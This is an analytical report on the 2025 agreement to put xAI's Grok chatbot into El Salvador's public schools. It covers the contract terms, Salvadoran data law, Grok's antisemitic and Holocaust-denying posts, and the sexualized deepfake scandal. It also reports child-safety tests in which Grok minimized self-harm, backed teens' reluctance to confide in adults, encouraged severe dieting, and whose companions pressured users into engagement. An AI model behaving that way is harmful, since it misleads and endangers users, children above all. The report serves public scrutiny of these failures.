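# Grok in El Salvador's public schools: the December 2025 agreement between xAI and the Bukele government

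## What xAI and El Salvador agreed, and what they did not disclose

On 11 December 2025, the American company xAI and the government of El Salvador announced that xAI's chatbot, Grok, would tutor more than one million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years. An AI tutor uses a language model to explain material, set exercises and adjust them to the pupil's level. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, and Nayib Bukele, the president of El Salvador, presented the plan as the first nationwide plan of its kind. It drew attention abroad for its size and for the choice of Grok, which earlier in 2025 had published posts that appeared to praise Adolf Hitler (Associated Press, *El Salvador teams up with Elon Musk's xAI*, 2025).

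### The company, the chatbot and the president

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a rival to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Grok is the name of both xAI's chatbot and the family of language models it runs on. These models learn to write text from huge amounts of existing text. People use the chatbot in its own app or on the social network X.

xAI has changed hands since the announcement. At the start of 2026, it and X belonged to a parent company called XAI Holdings, which had billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). In February, SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, said it was buying xAI (Fox Business, *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal valued at over $1T*). The business took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*), and by October Musk was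 suggesting another name (Lange, 2026, *Elon Musk Is Renaming SpaceX's AI Arm for the Third Time*). El Salvador's partner is therefore now a division of SpaceX, though the agreement uses the name xAI.

Bukele has governed since 2019. His campaign against gangs has made him very popular, while human rights groups say thousands of innocent people are in prison, as The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* noted. The state of exception behind that campaign began in 2022 and was still in force in April 2026, according to Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026). In schools, Bukele is pushing new rules on discipline and courtesy and a ban on "inclusive language", meaning gender-neutral forms of Spanish words.

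Bukele has adopted a technology for the whole country before. In 2021 El Salvador became the first state to make bitcoin legal tender. Three years later, about 92 percent of Salvadorans still did not use it, according to a Central American University survey cited in AFP's report on the Grok deal (NDTV, *El Salvador To Deploy Musk's Grok In Over 5,000 Public Schools*, 2025). In 2025, under pressure from the International Monetary Fund, the legislature made accepting bitcoin voluntary. By then the government had turned to AI, signing an agreement with Google in 2023 to modernize public services. A month before the xAI announcement, Bukele presented DoctorSV, a medical app with AI assistance that Google supports. Bitcoin's low uptake is a reason for caution about the Grok announcement, because even a national launch backed by law is little indication of how many people will use a technology.

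### The terms

The public record of the agreement consists of two texts. In a short statement, xAI (2025) promised to deploy Grok in the 5,000 schools over two years, with tutoring that follows the curriculum and adapts to each pupil's pace, preferences and level of mastery. The statement calls teachers "collaborative partners" but does not describe their part in a lesson. In a longer joint press release, which AI Spectrum India published in English, the government and xAI promise the system to every Salvadoran student and say they will develop it together. The Spanish version in the Salvadoran outlet Dinero specifies the national curriculum.

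"Over one million" is most of the country's public school population but perhaps not all of it. AFP put the total at more than 1.2 million, from kindergarten through high school. The parties may have rounded loosely or meant to leave out the youngest children. Neither text explains the gap, and both quote Musk referring to "every student". AFP's figure averages about 240 pupils for each of some 5,000 schools, so the plan has to work in many small schools. The two-year term ends in December 2027. According to *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (Minero, 2026), Bukele has since said that all public schools will have AI tutors 18 months from September 2026, about three months after the original term ends.

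The parties also say that their joint research will produce methods, datasets and "regulatory practices" for other countries to follow. While they build the system, they promise to establish the governance, auditing and safety frameworks that responsible classroom use requires. The parties do not specify in either text what the datasets would contain. They could be exercises that teachers have checked, which would be uncontroversial, or records of what a million children typed, what they got wrong and how long they took.

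In both texts, Bukele calls El Salvador "a testbed for innovation", or *laboratorio de innovación* in the Spanish version. He meant it as a boast, and his government has used similar language since. In April 2026, Stacy Herbert, the head of its National Bitcoin Office, called the country "the World's AI Sandbox", Global Voices reported. The same article quotes Rafael Aguirre, secretary of a doctors' union, complaining that DoctorSV had turned El Salvador into a "testing lab" again, as bitcoin had. The term is harder to defend when it applies to schoolchildren, because pupils in a compulsory class do not volunteer for a trial.

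The claim to be the "world's first nationwide AI-powered education program" is too broad. In February 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement with Estonia to give pupils and teachers in its secondary schools access to ChatGPT Edu, starting with the tenth and eleventh grades. That is a nationwide programme by any ordinary reading. The joint release makes a narrower claim, that El Salvador would be the first country with personalized AI tutoring across its entire public school system. The Estonian agreement does not contradict this because it leaves out the lower grades, but El Salvador's full coverage is a goal for 2027.

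Estonia remains the usual example of a country that welcomes AI in class. *From Mamdani's veto to enthusiasm in Estonia* (Willis, 2026) reports that Estonia's education minister argues for redesigning how children learn because they already use AI at home. The same article reports that in September 2026 Los Angeles banned AI from its public classrooms for the school year, and New York's mayor announced a moratorium on AI tools for pupils.

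### What the announcement left out

Neither text gives a price, and neither party seems to have published the contract. In an August 2026 interview, Jen Kha, a managing partner at the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said that El Salvador had put Grok in its schools "gratis", as translated into Spanish in Martínez's *Bukele anticipa "noticias fantásticas" sobre Grok en escuelas* (2026). El Salvador in English's *Elon Musk Highlights El Salvador's Free Grok Access for Schools* (2026) repeated this as fact. Musk shared a post about the interview, and Bukele replied that great news would follow within a week, but neither mentioned money. Neither xAI nor the government appears to have confirmed the price.

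So the claim that Grok is free rests on Kha. She does not speak for either party, and her firm, a16z, is hardly neutral. Two weeks earlier, *Cursor + SpaceXAI* (Wang, Bornstein and Casado, 2026) had promoted xAI on a16z's website. She may well be right, since a company that wants to sell to other governments has good reason to give the first one a bargain, and xAI's statement ends with a contact address for governments interested in similar projects. Even then, Grok might be free permanently or only for a trial period, and someone would still have to pay for tablets, connections and teacher training. Minero reports that the government's wider programme of AI tutors has drawn international funding.

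The two texts promise equal tutoring to rural and urban children but do not specify what device a child will use or how a remote school will get online. The Tico Times remarked on the day that xAI had not explained the technical details. In September 2026, Bukele announced that the renovated school in the rural district of Los Toles would have internet and AI tutors from that day, according to Diario La Página's *Nayib Bukele anuncia tutores con inteligencia artificial para nueva escuela* (2026). This suggests that schools are being connected one at a time as they are renovated. One school is weak evidence for 5,000, but it does show that the state still had to provide the connection in Los Toles.

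The texts also give little detail about the product. They mention a "frontier" Grok model but do not name the version, which matters because a developer can change a model's behaviour considerably from one version to the next. They do not say whether pupils would get a separate school edition or the ordinary chatbot, what filters would block unsuitable answers, or how old a child must be to use it. AFP's student total starts at kindergarten, so "every student", taken literally, includes children who cannot yet read. The joint release calls Grok a "maximally truth-seeking AI companion", an unfortunate choice of words because xAI also uses "companion" for the animated characters in the Grok app, some of which are sexualized. The Spanish text uses *sistema* ("system") instead.

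The last question is who holds the pupils' data, for how long, and whether xAI may train future models on it. *Microsoft no podrá usar los datos de estudiantes* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Microsoft signed an agreement with the American Federation of Teachers, a US union, that bars the company from training its AI on student data. The agreement was due to take effect on 1 November 2026 for institutions with existing contracts. No comparable public commitment from xAI to El Salvador has come to light.

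### What Salvadoran law requires

Two recent statutes fill part of the gap. The older is the data protection law, the Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador's *Ley para la Protección de Datos Personales* (2024). Anyone who handles personal data may collect only what a specific and legitimate purpose needs. Article 42 puts the best interests of the child first and requires that children and their parents be told about their rights in advance, in language a child can follow. Using a child's data without the prior consent of parents or guardians is a "very serious" infringement, with a fine of 26 to 40 monthly minimum wages. At the 2025 rate of a little over $400 a month, the maximum is about $16,000, a small sum for xAI, a division of SpaceX.

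The state has much more room to use personal data. Under article 46, public bodies may collect and process it within their legal powers, even without express consent. A family can still see and correct the data, but it can demand deletion only where another legal duty requires it, and it cannot object where the processing serves a public-interest task. A ministry would surely argue that a national tutoring programme is such a task. The text does not make clear how article 46 fits with the penalty for using children's data without parental consent, but a parent who wanted to keep a child out of the system would have a weak case.

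xAI comes in through article 49. A public body may pass data to a contractor whose service requires it, provided the contractor signs a confidentiality agreement and accepts all the duties in the data protection law. One of those duties bears directly on training. Article 32 forbids private companies to use personal data for any purpose other than the one for which they collected it, unless the person concerned authorizes it. Feeding pupils' conversations into the next commercial version of Grok looks like a different purpose. xAI would have two ways round the problem. The contract could define improvement of the model as part of the service, or the company could first strip the data of everything that identifies a child, because the law does not require consent for anonymized data. If the messages travel to servers in the United States, article 44 adds a further condition: the receiving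 country must offer equivalent protection, or the exporter must guarantee it, and the person concerned must as a rule consent beforehand.

The second statute, the Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador's *Ley de Fomento a Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías*, dates from February 2025 and exists to promote AI. Article 5 lists informed consent and data minimization among the principles that all AI activity must respect. Article 6 applies the law to agreements between the state and private companies, which include the xAI deal. Article 18 gives people notice of a decision, an explanation and an appeal to a human when someone uses AI commercially or to decide on access to rights or services. It is arguable whether an AI tutor moving a child down a level counts as such a decision.

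The AI law also limits liability. Developers who join a national register and follow the technical rules are not responsible for the unintended results of experimental work, provided they do not deploy it commercially or interfere directly with users' rights. Bukele's term "testbed" could therefore matter legally. If Grok is free, xAI could try to argue that its work in the schools is experimental and not commercial. The argument looks weak, because the law defines a sandbox as an isolated virtual environment, which a classroom is not, but neither announcement rules it out. Article 23 leaves ownership in joint projects, including ownership of the datasets, to the contract between the parties, which the public has not seen.

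The State Cybersecurity Agency and a new National Artificial Intelligence Agency, whose director the president appoints and may dismiss for cause, enforce the statute. The statute requires the AI agency, regardless of the xAI agreement, to draw up a risk assessment framework that is compulsory for systems that handle personal data. The joint release promised separate governance, auditing and safety frameworks for classrooms, but these do not seem to have been made public.

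### The case for Grok and the first objections

The supporters' best argument is that a pupil who is stuck on a sum can ask a tutor for another explanation without waiting for the teacher. xAI promised this to rural communities as much as to cities, and if it works, children with the least help at home will gain the most. But the argument applies to AI tutors in general. Neither announcement cites a trial of Grok as a tutor or explains why El Salvador chose it over its competitors, including Google, which was already a partner of the government.

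The reasons for choosing Grok over other chatbots look political. Musk markets it as a corrective to the liberal bias he sees in the others, and xAI and the government promote its "truth and objectivity" in their joint release. Katie Miller, a conservative podcaster who had worked for Musk, praised the deal for giving pupils "non-woke" tools, and Musk reposted her. That pitch suits Bukele, who has banned inclusive language from state schools. The deal also let him say that his country had jumped ahead of richer ones, and it gave xAI a national school system to show to other governments. None of this shows whether Grok is a good tutor.

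The Guardian objected to the choice of Grok because of its history of antisemitic and extremist output. AFP raised a similar objection, describing Grok in the first sentence of its report as an alleged "Holocaust-denying" chatbot and later mentioning a French investigation into such comments. Neither objection depends on the undisclosed contract terms, because Grok had made the statements publicly on X in the months before the announcement.

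## Antisemitic and false statements by Grok

Between May and November 2025, Grok published three sets of false or antisemitic statements that made international news. All came from the version of Grok that answers people on X, not from a tutor. Their relevance to schools therefore depends on what caused them.

### How Grok produces a reply on X

A user on X calls up Grok by tagging its account under a post. Software then assembles a text for the language model to respond to. This text normally starts with the system prompt (xAI's standing instructions on rules and tone), followed by the user's question, the post it refers to and sometimes other posts from X. The model writes its reply piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation. A filter may check the reply and block it.

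The words a language model predicts depend on its training. A model trained on the internet learns patterns from histories of the Holocaust and from the writings of people who deny it. Developers train it further to favour reliable answers, but the other patterns remain, and some prompts can still elicit them. Instructions control a model only loosely. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said that models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

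A failure can start in the model, the prompt, the posts from X or the filter. A company can fix a prompt in minutes, but retraining a model is slow and expensive.

### "White genocide", May 2025

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that white South Africans are the victims of an organized extermination. Users had mostly asked about something else. A baseball podcast, for instance, had asked for a Baltimore Orioles player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025).

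xAI blamed the system prompt. At about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, it said, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Its review process for prompt changes had been "circumvented", the company added in a statement that Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quoted. It reversed the change and promised extra checks, public system prompts and a monitoring team on duty around the clock.

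The outside evidence fits this explanation. A fault in the trained model would be unlikely to appear one morning and vanish the same day, while an instruction to raise a topic would produce irrelevant replies like these. SpaceDaily reported that Grok also told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject. Chatbots often invent explanations of their own behaviour, so this statement is weak evidence on its own, but it matches the company's admission.

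xAI had already blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025), so its controls had failed twice in about three months. In the same week in May, Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. xAI did not make clear whether the altered prompt was responsible, and the prompt's instruction about South Africa does not obviously explain that answer.

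### "MechaHitler", July 2025

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". By the following Tuesday, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. It singled out a user with the surname Steinberg, then posted stereotypes about Jews. When someone asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", meaning Jewish people, Grok named Hitler. NPR reported that neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust.

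The company stopped Grok's text replies that day, deleted many of the posts and said it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". That suggests Grok previously had no such filter or one that was much too weak.

On 12 July, xAI apologized for Grok's "horrific behavior". It blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, which had run for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to posts by X users, including extremist ones. xAI said the update was "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre recorded that the update had brought back old instructions, including one that told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Other instructions led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it answered, according to The Decoder's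 *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* (2025). xAI removed the old code and said it had restructured the system.

xAI blamed the prompt and the posts from X, and said the model was not at fault. The first part of that explanation is believable, because extremists were feeding Grok extremist posts, and copying the tone of a neo-Nazi thread would produce neo-Nazi replies. But the old code was probably not the only instruction at fault. Over that weekend xAI had also added a line to the current prompt telling Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Another line told it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. xAI removed the first line on the Tuesday, and NPR treated that line as the apparent cause. Staff had written both lines deliberately, and Gizmodo later described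 the update as an attempt to correct what Musk called a "center-left bias".

The claim that the model had nothing to do with it is much harder to accept. None of these instructions mentions Hitler. The model supplied the name, either from its training or by following the thread, and a model trained more strongly against such answers would have refused under the same prompt. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) listed Grok's training as a likely contributor, alongside its instructions and the material it gathers. Musk also seemed to think the model needed work. Before the episode he had promised to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" to correct what Grok learned from, and the day after the apology he complained that the internet contained far more left-wing than right-wing material, in a post that Maginative reproduced.

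As part of its repairs in May, xAI had promised continuous monitoring, yet the faulty update ran for 16 hours. It had also begun to publish Grok's prompts, but this protects users only if the published text includes everything the model receives, and xAI said old code had added further text.

### The Auschwitz post, November 2025

On 17 November 2025, under a post about a French neo-Nazi, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus and not for mass executions. This is a standard argument of Holocaust deniers, who exploit the fact that the camp also used Zyklon B, a pesticide, to kill lice in clothing. The delousing took place in separate rooms. In the gas chambers, the SS used Zyklon B to murder people, and about a million Jews died at Auschwitz.

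The post was still online two days later and had a million views, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'* (AFP, 2025). Grok's account later posted that the reply was wrong and had been deleted. X offered no explanation, and neither X nor xAI immediately answered questions from AP. When AP asked Grok about Auschwitz that Friday, its answers appeared accurate. xAI may have fixed the fault by then. It is just as possible that the model usually answers correctly but makes errors in certain settings, such as a thread full of far-right posts, which a handful of direct questions would not reveal.

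The post's wording shows a weakness in the July repair. A hate speech filter detects abuse, but the post contained no insults or slurs and read like a dry note on ventilation systems. To block it, a filter would have had to identify the history as false.

France makes it a crime to deny Nazi crimes against humanity. The Paris prosecutor's office added the post to an investigation of X's algorithm that it had opened in January 2025. Government ministers reported Grok's output to the prosecutor, and two rights groups, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH) and SOS Racisme, filed a criminal complaint. In February 2026, police searched X's Paris offices, and LDH welcomed the search in *Perquisition dans les locaux de X* (2026). Musk and Linda Yaccarino, the former chief executive of X, did not attend voluntary interviews on 20 April.

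On 6 May the Paris prosecutor's office passed the case to investigating judges, who have wider powers. It listed nine suspected offences, including the denial, "facilitated" by Grok, of crimes against humanity (Parquet de Paris, 2026). Others concern personal data, the algorithm and sexual images. The office asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation. Under French procedure, this would make them official suspects, and the judges would decide later whether to send the case to trial. The Washington Examiner's *French authorities elevate Musk and X investigation to criminal inquiry* (2026) overstated the May step by calling it an "indictment".

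The judges do not seem to have granted the request yet. In late August 2026, Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk's formal investigation in a forthcoming book (Noude, 2026, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*), and no later decision has become public. X "categorically denies any wrongdoing", and Musk called the February search a "political attack" (Hendrix, 2026, *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*). The US Justice Department reportedly refused to help the French. That is unfortunate for El Salvador too, because prosecutors had said they would examine how the AI works, and xAI has not explained the post.

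### How Grok compares with other chatbots

Grok posts its answers in public, where journalists can see them, while most chatbots answer in private, so three scandals do not show that Grok is worse than its rivals. A fair comparison requires asking them all the same questions.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, tested six AI models between August and October 2025. *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (ADL, 2026) describes more than 25,000 chats, or roughly 4,000 per model if ADL divided them evenly. The researchers wrote as ordinary users would, without trying to trick the models. They tested anti-Jewish claims, anti-Zionist claims and extremism, each through survey questions, open requests, longer conversations, document summaries and images.

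Anthropic's Claude came first with 80 points out of 100. Grok came last with 21, according to JNS, a Jewish news agency. Grok did well on survey questions but scored zero on five of the 15 combinations of subject and format, Gizmodo reported. In one type of task, the researchers gave a model an article denying the Holocaust and asked for a summary with talking points. A good answer points out that the article is false rather than helping to make its case.

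Grok's score of 21 should be interpreted cautiously. ADL's index counts hostility to Zionism as a form of antisemitism, a classification many people dispute. The models generally did better on Holocaust denial than on anti-Zionist or extremist material, so Grok may have scored higher on Holocaust denial alone than overall. ADL's announcement does not name the version of Grok tested and warns that results could differ today. ADL was not a longtime opponent of Musk, and had defended him earlier in 2025 when many Jewish organizations did not. Most importantly, Grok came last even though by August xAI had removed the code it blamed for "MechaHitler" and released a new model, Grok 4. This is the best available evidence that the problem went beyond one bad update, though it does not show whether the model or its prompt was responsible.

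Grok seems much closer to other chatbots in general factual accuracy. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a quiz on technical fields that scores models from -100 to 100 and deducts points for false answers. Grok 4 scored 1, which put it third in a ranking from around the start of 2026, behind versions of Google's Gemini (13) and Claude (10). All the main chatbots are unreliable on current affairs. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and nearly 36 percent of their combined answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

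Grok has since become more capable. Version 4.6, from August 2026, scored 23 points above version 4.3 on a general index of ability, according to *Grok 4.6 Achieves 61 on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Enhancing SpaceXAI's Position* (2026). Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the ADL test on the newer versions, so it is unknown whether they handle antisemitism better.

xAI's general answer to its critics is that Grok seeks the truth. The July apology spoke of "helpful and truthful responses", and the joint release with El Salvador used similar language. There is something to this. Grok has contradicted its owner in public and once named Musk as the top spreader of misinformation on X. But Musk's reaction to another answer undercuts the claim. Grok had written that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since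 2016, which NPR noted was true. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. If the head of the company treats a correct answer as a defect, "truth-seeking" is not much of a guarantee for a history lesson.

### What a school version would change

Critics of the agreement argue, in effect, that a chatbot which praised Hitler should not teach children. This argument is weak if it means that pupils will meet "MechaHitler" in class, because a tutor could have its own system prompt, a stricter filter and no access to X, and neo-Nazis would not be taking part in the conversation. Different versions of Grok already behave differently. OODA Loop's *xAI gave us early access to Grok 4* (2025) reported that Artificial Analysis, which tested Grok 4 directly, warned that the version on X might differ because consumer apps usually add their own instructions.

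The objection is much stronger when it concerns the model and the company. A school edition would still run on a model that xAI trains, and outsiders know little about that training. xAI launched Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model and its safety tests, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* (2025). In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave the company a score of zero for disclosing which user data it trains on. xAI would also control the school prompt, and its staff had changed Grok's instructions with bad results in February, May and July 2025. The company's practices may have improved since then. After a wave of departures, Musk said in March 2026 that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over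 xAI Omissions* (2026). But the people who left may include some who had learned from the earlier mistakes.

If a 13-year-old in a history lesson asks what the gas chambers were for, Grok needs to answer that Nazi Germany built them to murder people, above all Jews, as part of a genocide that killed six million. It would very probably get this right, since it did well on ADL's survey questions and passed AP's check. A question from a pupil who has seen a video about typhus and asks whether the chambers were really for disinfection would be harder. Grok would need to acknowledge that the camp deloused clothing with the same chemical and explain why this does not change what the gas chambers were for. If the pupil asks for a summary of the video's transcript, the task is close to the one ADL used.

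The system prompt can help if it includes the pupil's age, the lesson topic and an instruction to correct false history even when the pupil asks only for a summary. But instructions like those of July 2025, to distrust the media or welcome politically incorrect claims, would push the model towards treating the murder of the Jews as open to debate. The tutor could draw on textbook passages checked by a historian instead of posts from X. If it searches the open web, material from Holocaust denial sites can enter the conversation as extremist posts did.

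A filter that blocks words such as "gas", "murder" and "Jews" would stop the correct answer, and it might let through the calm falsehood about ventilation. A useful filter would have to compare the reply with the checked passage, which probably means using a second language model that can also make mistakes. If a million pupils each asked the question once and one answer in 10,000 was false, 100 children would be taught Holocaust denial. The ministry could estimate the actual error rate before any lessons take place by asking the school edition thousands of such questions in Spanish, and it could repeat the test whenever xAI changes the model or the prompt.

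## Sexualized content and the protection of children

When xAI and El Salvador announced their agreement on 11 December 2025, the Grok app had been offering sexualized characters for about five months. The best-known scandal involving Grok and children, over images in which real people were digitally undressed, began two weeks later. Critics can fairly ask why the Salvadoran government accepted the characters and how it responded to the scandal, which it could not have been expected to foresee.

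### Before the agreement

xAI launched the app's first companions in July 2025. TechCrunch's *‘Among the worst we’ve seen’* described two of them. Ani is a young woman in anime style. Rudi is a red panda with two personalities, a crude "Bad Rudi" and a "Good Rudi" who tells children stories. Ani wears revealing outfits and steers conversations towards sex, according to Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that studies young people and technology. That summer xAI also released Grok Imagine, which makes pictures and videos, with a "spicy mode" for adult content.

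People were already misusing the image tools. From about April 2025, users could ask Grok's account on X to edit a photo, and it posted the result publicly. Common Sense Media cites a reporter who traced sexual deepfakes of real people back to June or July. A deepfake is a picture, video or recording made or altered with AI.

Common Sense Media began testing in November 2025 whether teenagers' accounts could reach the adult features. It published the results in January 2026, so the Salvadoran government could not have read them before the announcement. Officials could still have tested Grok themselves by opening an account as a 14-year-old and talking to Good Rudi for an afternoon.

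xAI had few people working on these risks. Internal documents put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, as Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, noted. By one estimate, the chatbot had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

### The images of December and January

The fullest official account of the scandal is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation under Canada's privacy law for businesses. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures of other users. DW reported that many people complained that Grok was being used to partly or fully undress women and children in images.

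On 28 December, Grok generated and posted a sexualized image of two young girls. News reports gave their ages as 12 to 16, an estimate taken from an apology that Grok posted, which blamed a failure in safeguards. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reports that a user had asked for the apology and that, as of 2 January, neither xAI nor Musk had publicly acknowledged the incident. The Canadian commissioner later described the post simply as an apology from Grok's account, but an apology generated at a user's request is not a statement from the company.

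AI Forensics, a nonprofit, analysed about 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, and about 2 percent, or 400 images, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Not all of those 400 were sexual images of children, and the group includes people who looked 18. Thirty of the images showed young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes, according to Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*. That is a small share, but Grok was producing an enormous number of images.

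Estimates of that scale vary, but even the lowest figures imply much more than a handful of people exploiting a loophole. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, another nonprofit, put the total at about 3 million sexualized deepfakes between 29 December and 8 January, or over 11,000 an hour, including more than 23,000 images of children. Press reports for roughly the same period gave more than 6,000 an hour and 1.8 million in all. The commissioner listed these figures without explaining the Center's method and took no position on the exact volume. Vergnolle describes all 23,000 images of children as child sexual abuse material, a stronger claim than the commissioner's summary supports.

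### How xAI and X responded

When AP asked xAI for comment in early January, it received the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies". X promised to remove illegal material, suspend accounts and work with the police. Musk warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Neither X nor Musk explained why Grok had produced the images.

The companies told the Canadian commissioner that they had begun investigating on 28 December. xAI introduced the main technical restrictions on 8 January, when it blocked Grok's account on X from making sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people and limited the account's image generation to paying subscribers. On 14 January, xAI extended the block to the Grok app, the website and the chatbot inside X.

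These steps helped. By 13 and 14 January, people in minimal clothing appeared in close to 10 percent of the images AI Forensics sampled, down from more than half. But Common Sense Media found on 15 January that a free account could still produce revealing deepfakes fairly easily. In March, X told the commissioner that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half. X did not give the original number, so the commissioner could not tell how many remained.

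xAI later added better detection of minors in images and tighter limits for people who do not pay. The commissioner welcomed the new safeguards but found that the companies had not shown that they worked.

### The investigations

Malaysia and Indonesia acted fastest and temporarily banned Grok. In June 2026 Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, concluded that xAI and X had broken privacy law by letting users turn photos of people into sexual images without those people's consent. The companies had argued that users were responsible because they typed the requests. Dufresne rejected this argument because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business.

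Dufresne asked the companies to suspend Grok Imagine until they could prove that the safeguards worked. They refused, and he had no power to compel them, according to The Canadian Press' *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). They agreed to annual outside audits and regular monitoring, but he left the case unresolved.

He found that when xAI assessed Grok's privacy risks, it rated the risk of people periodically generating sexualized deepfakes as "low." It had not considered that large numbers of users might do so, and it had not separately assessed Grok's public account on X, where most of the problems occurred. xAI has promised El Salvador a safety framework for classrooms. Given this record, someone outside the company should check that framework before pupils use the system.

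Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, has yet to reach a decision. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) opened on 12 January and originally covered illegal content and the protection of children. Ofcom identified a fault that let some accounts without a verified adult age reach pornography on X under specific conditions. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it. In October, Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case without making findings and kept the part on illegal content, which includes child sexual abuse material. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

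The European Commission had not decided its case by 3 December 2026 either. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the dangers of their services. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under the act assessed Grok. The French criminal investigation, which also covers the Auschwitz post, is still with the judges.

In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026 under consumer protection laws. They accuse the companies of leaving out standard safeguards and misleading the public about the fixes (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia argues that restricting the image tool to subscribers simply made the abuse profitable. It also points to Grok's published system prompt, which included the instruction to "assume good intent" and placed few limits on sexual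 content. If that is right, the safeguards were weak partly because xAI's staff wrote them that way. The states still have to prove their case, and both lawsuits draw heavily on press reports.

xAI, which has renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" and that it had tightened protections promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool. The Canadian timeline makes "promptly" hard to defend, because more than ten days passed between the start of the companies' investigation and the first technical block.

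### Tests with teenagers' accounts

The investigations mostly concern images, but Common Sense Media's assessment also covers ordinary conversation, which makes it more relevant to a tutor. From November 2025 to 22 January 2026, its testers used accounts representing ages 13 to 17 on the app, the website and X. They tried free and paid plans, with Kids Mode, a setting meant to make Grok suitable for minors, both on and off. In the app, they gave true ages on some accounts and false ones on others. They avoided techniques that most teenagers would not know.

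The website did not ask for the user's age and opened the adult companions to everyone. The app asked but accepted any answer. Users who answered that they were under 18 got a restricted version, with ordinary chat, two children's voice modes and Good Rudi as the only companion. Paying subscribers also got image generation. Grok did not adjust when users mentioned their classes or parents, or said they were underage.

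Kids Mode did not make Grok safe. On an account with a stated age of 14, Grok minimized sexual assault and told a joke insulting obese people. The image generator still produced sexualized pictures. In long conversations, even Good Rudi began to reply in the voices of the adult companions, with explicit sexual content.

The companions also encouraged users to come back. They sent notifications, unlocked new clothing for users who kept up a daily "streak", and raised the "relationship level" of people who spent more time talking. Some acted possessively and compared themselves with the user's real friends.

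Grok's replies about mental health are perhaps the most worrying for a school. It responded properly only to the most explicit statements about self-harm. When a tester joked about self-harm, Grok offered constant company and a heart emoji but did not ask whether the user was safe or suggest talking to an adult. When testers said they did not want to confide in adults, Grok endorsed their reluctance. It also encouraged a severe diet combined with heavy exercise. One tester got advice on how to make teachers cry, which would conflict with Bukele's new rules on courtesy in schools.

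Common Sense Media rated Grok's overall risk "unacceptable" and advised parents not to let teenagers use it. Klein (2026) reported in *'Grok' Chatbot Is Bad for Kids, Review Finds* that the group ranked Grok among the worst chatbots available. xAI does not seem to have replied publicly to the assessment.

The testers illustrated their findings with individual exchanges, which prove that the failures happened but do not show how often. The results describe Grok in mid-January 2026, and xAI has released newer models since. The testers also found that Grok keeps track of long conversations well, a strength that would help a tutor.

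### xAI's minimum age

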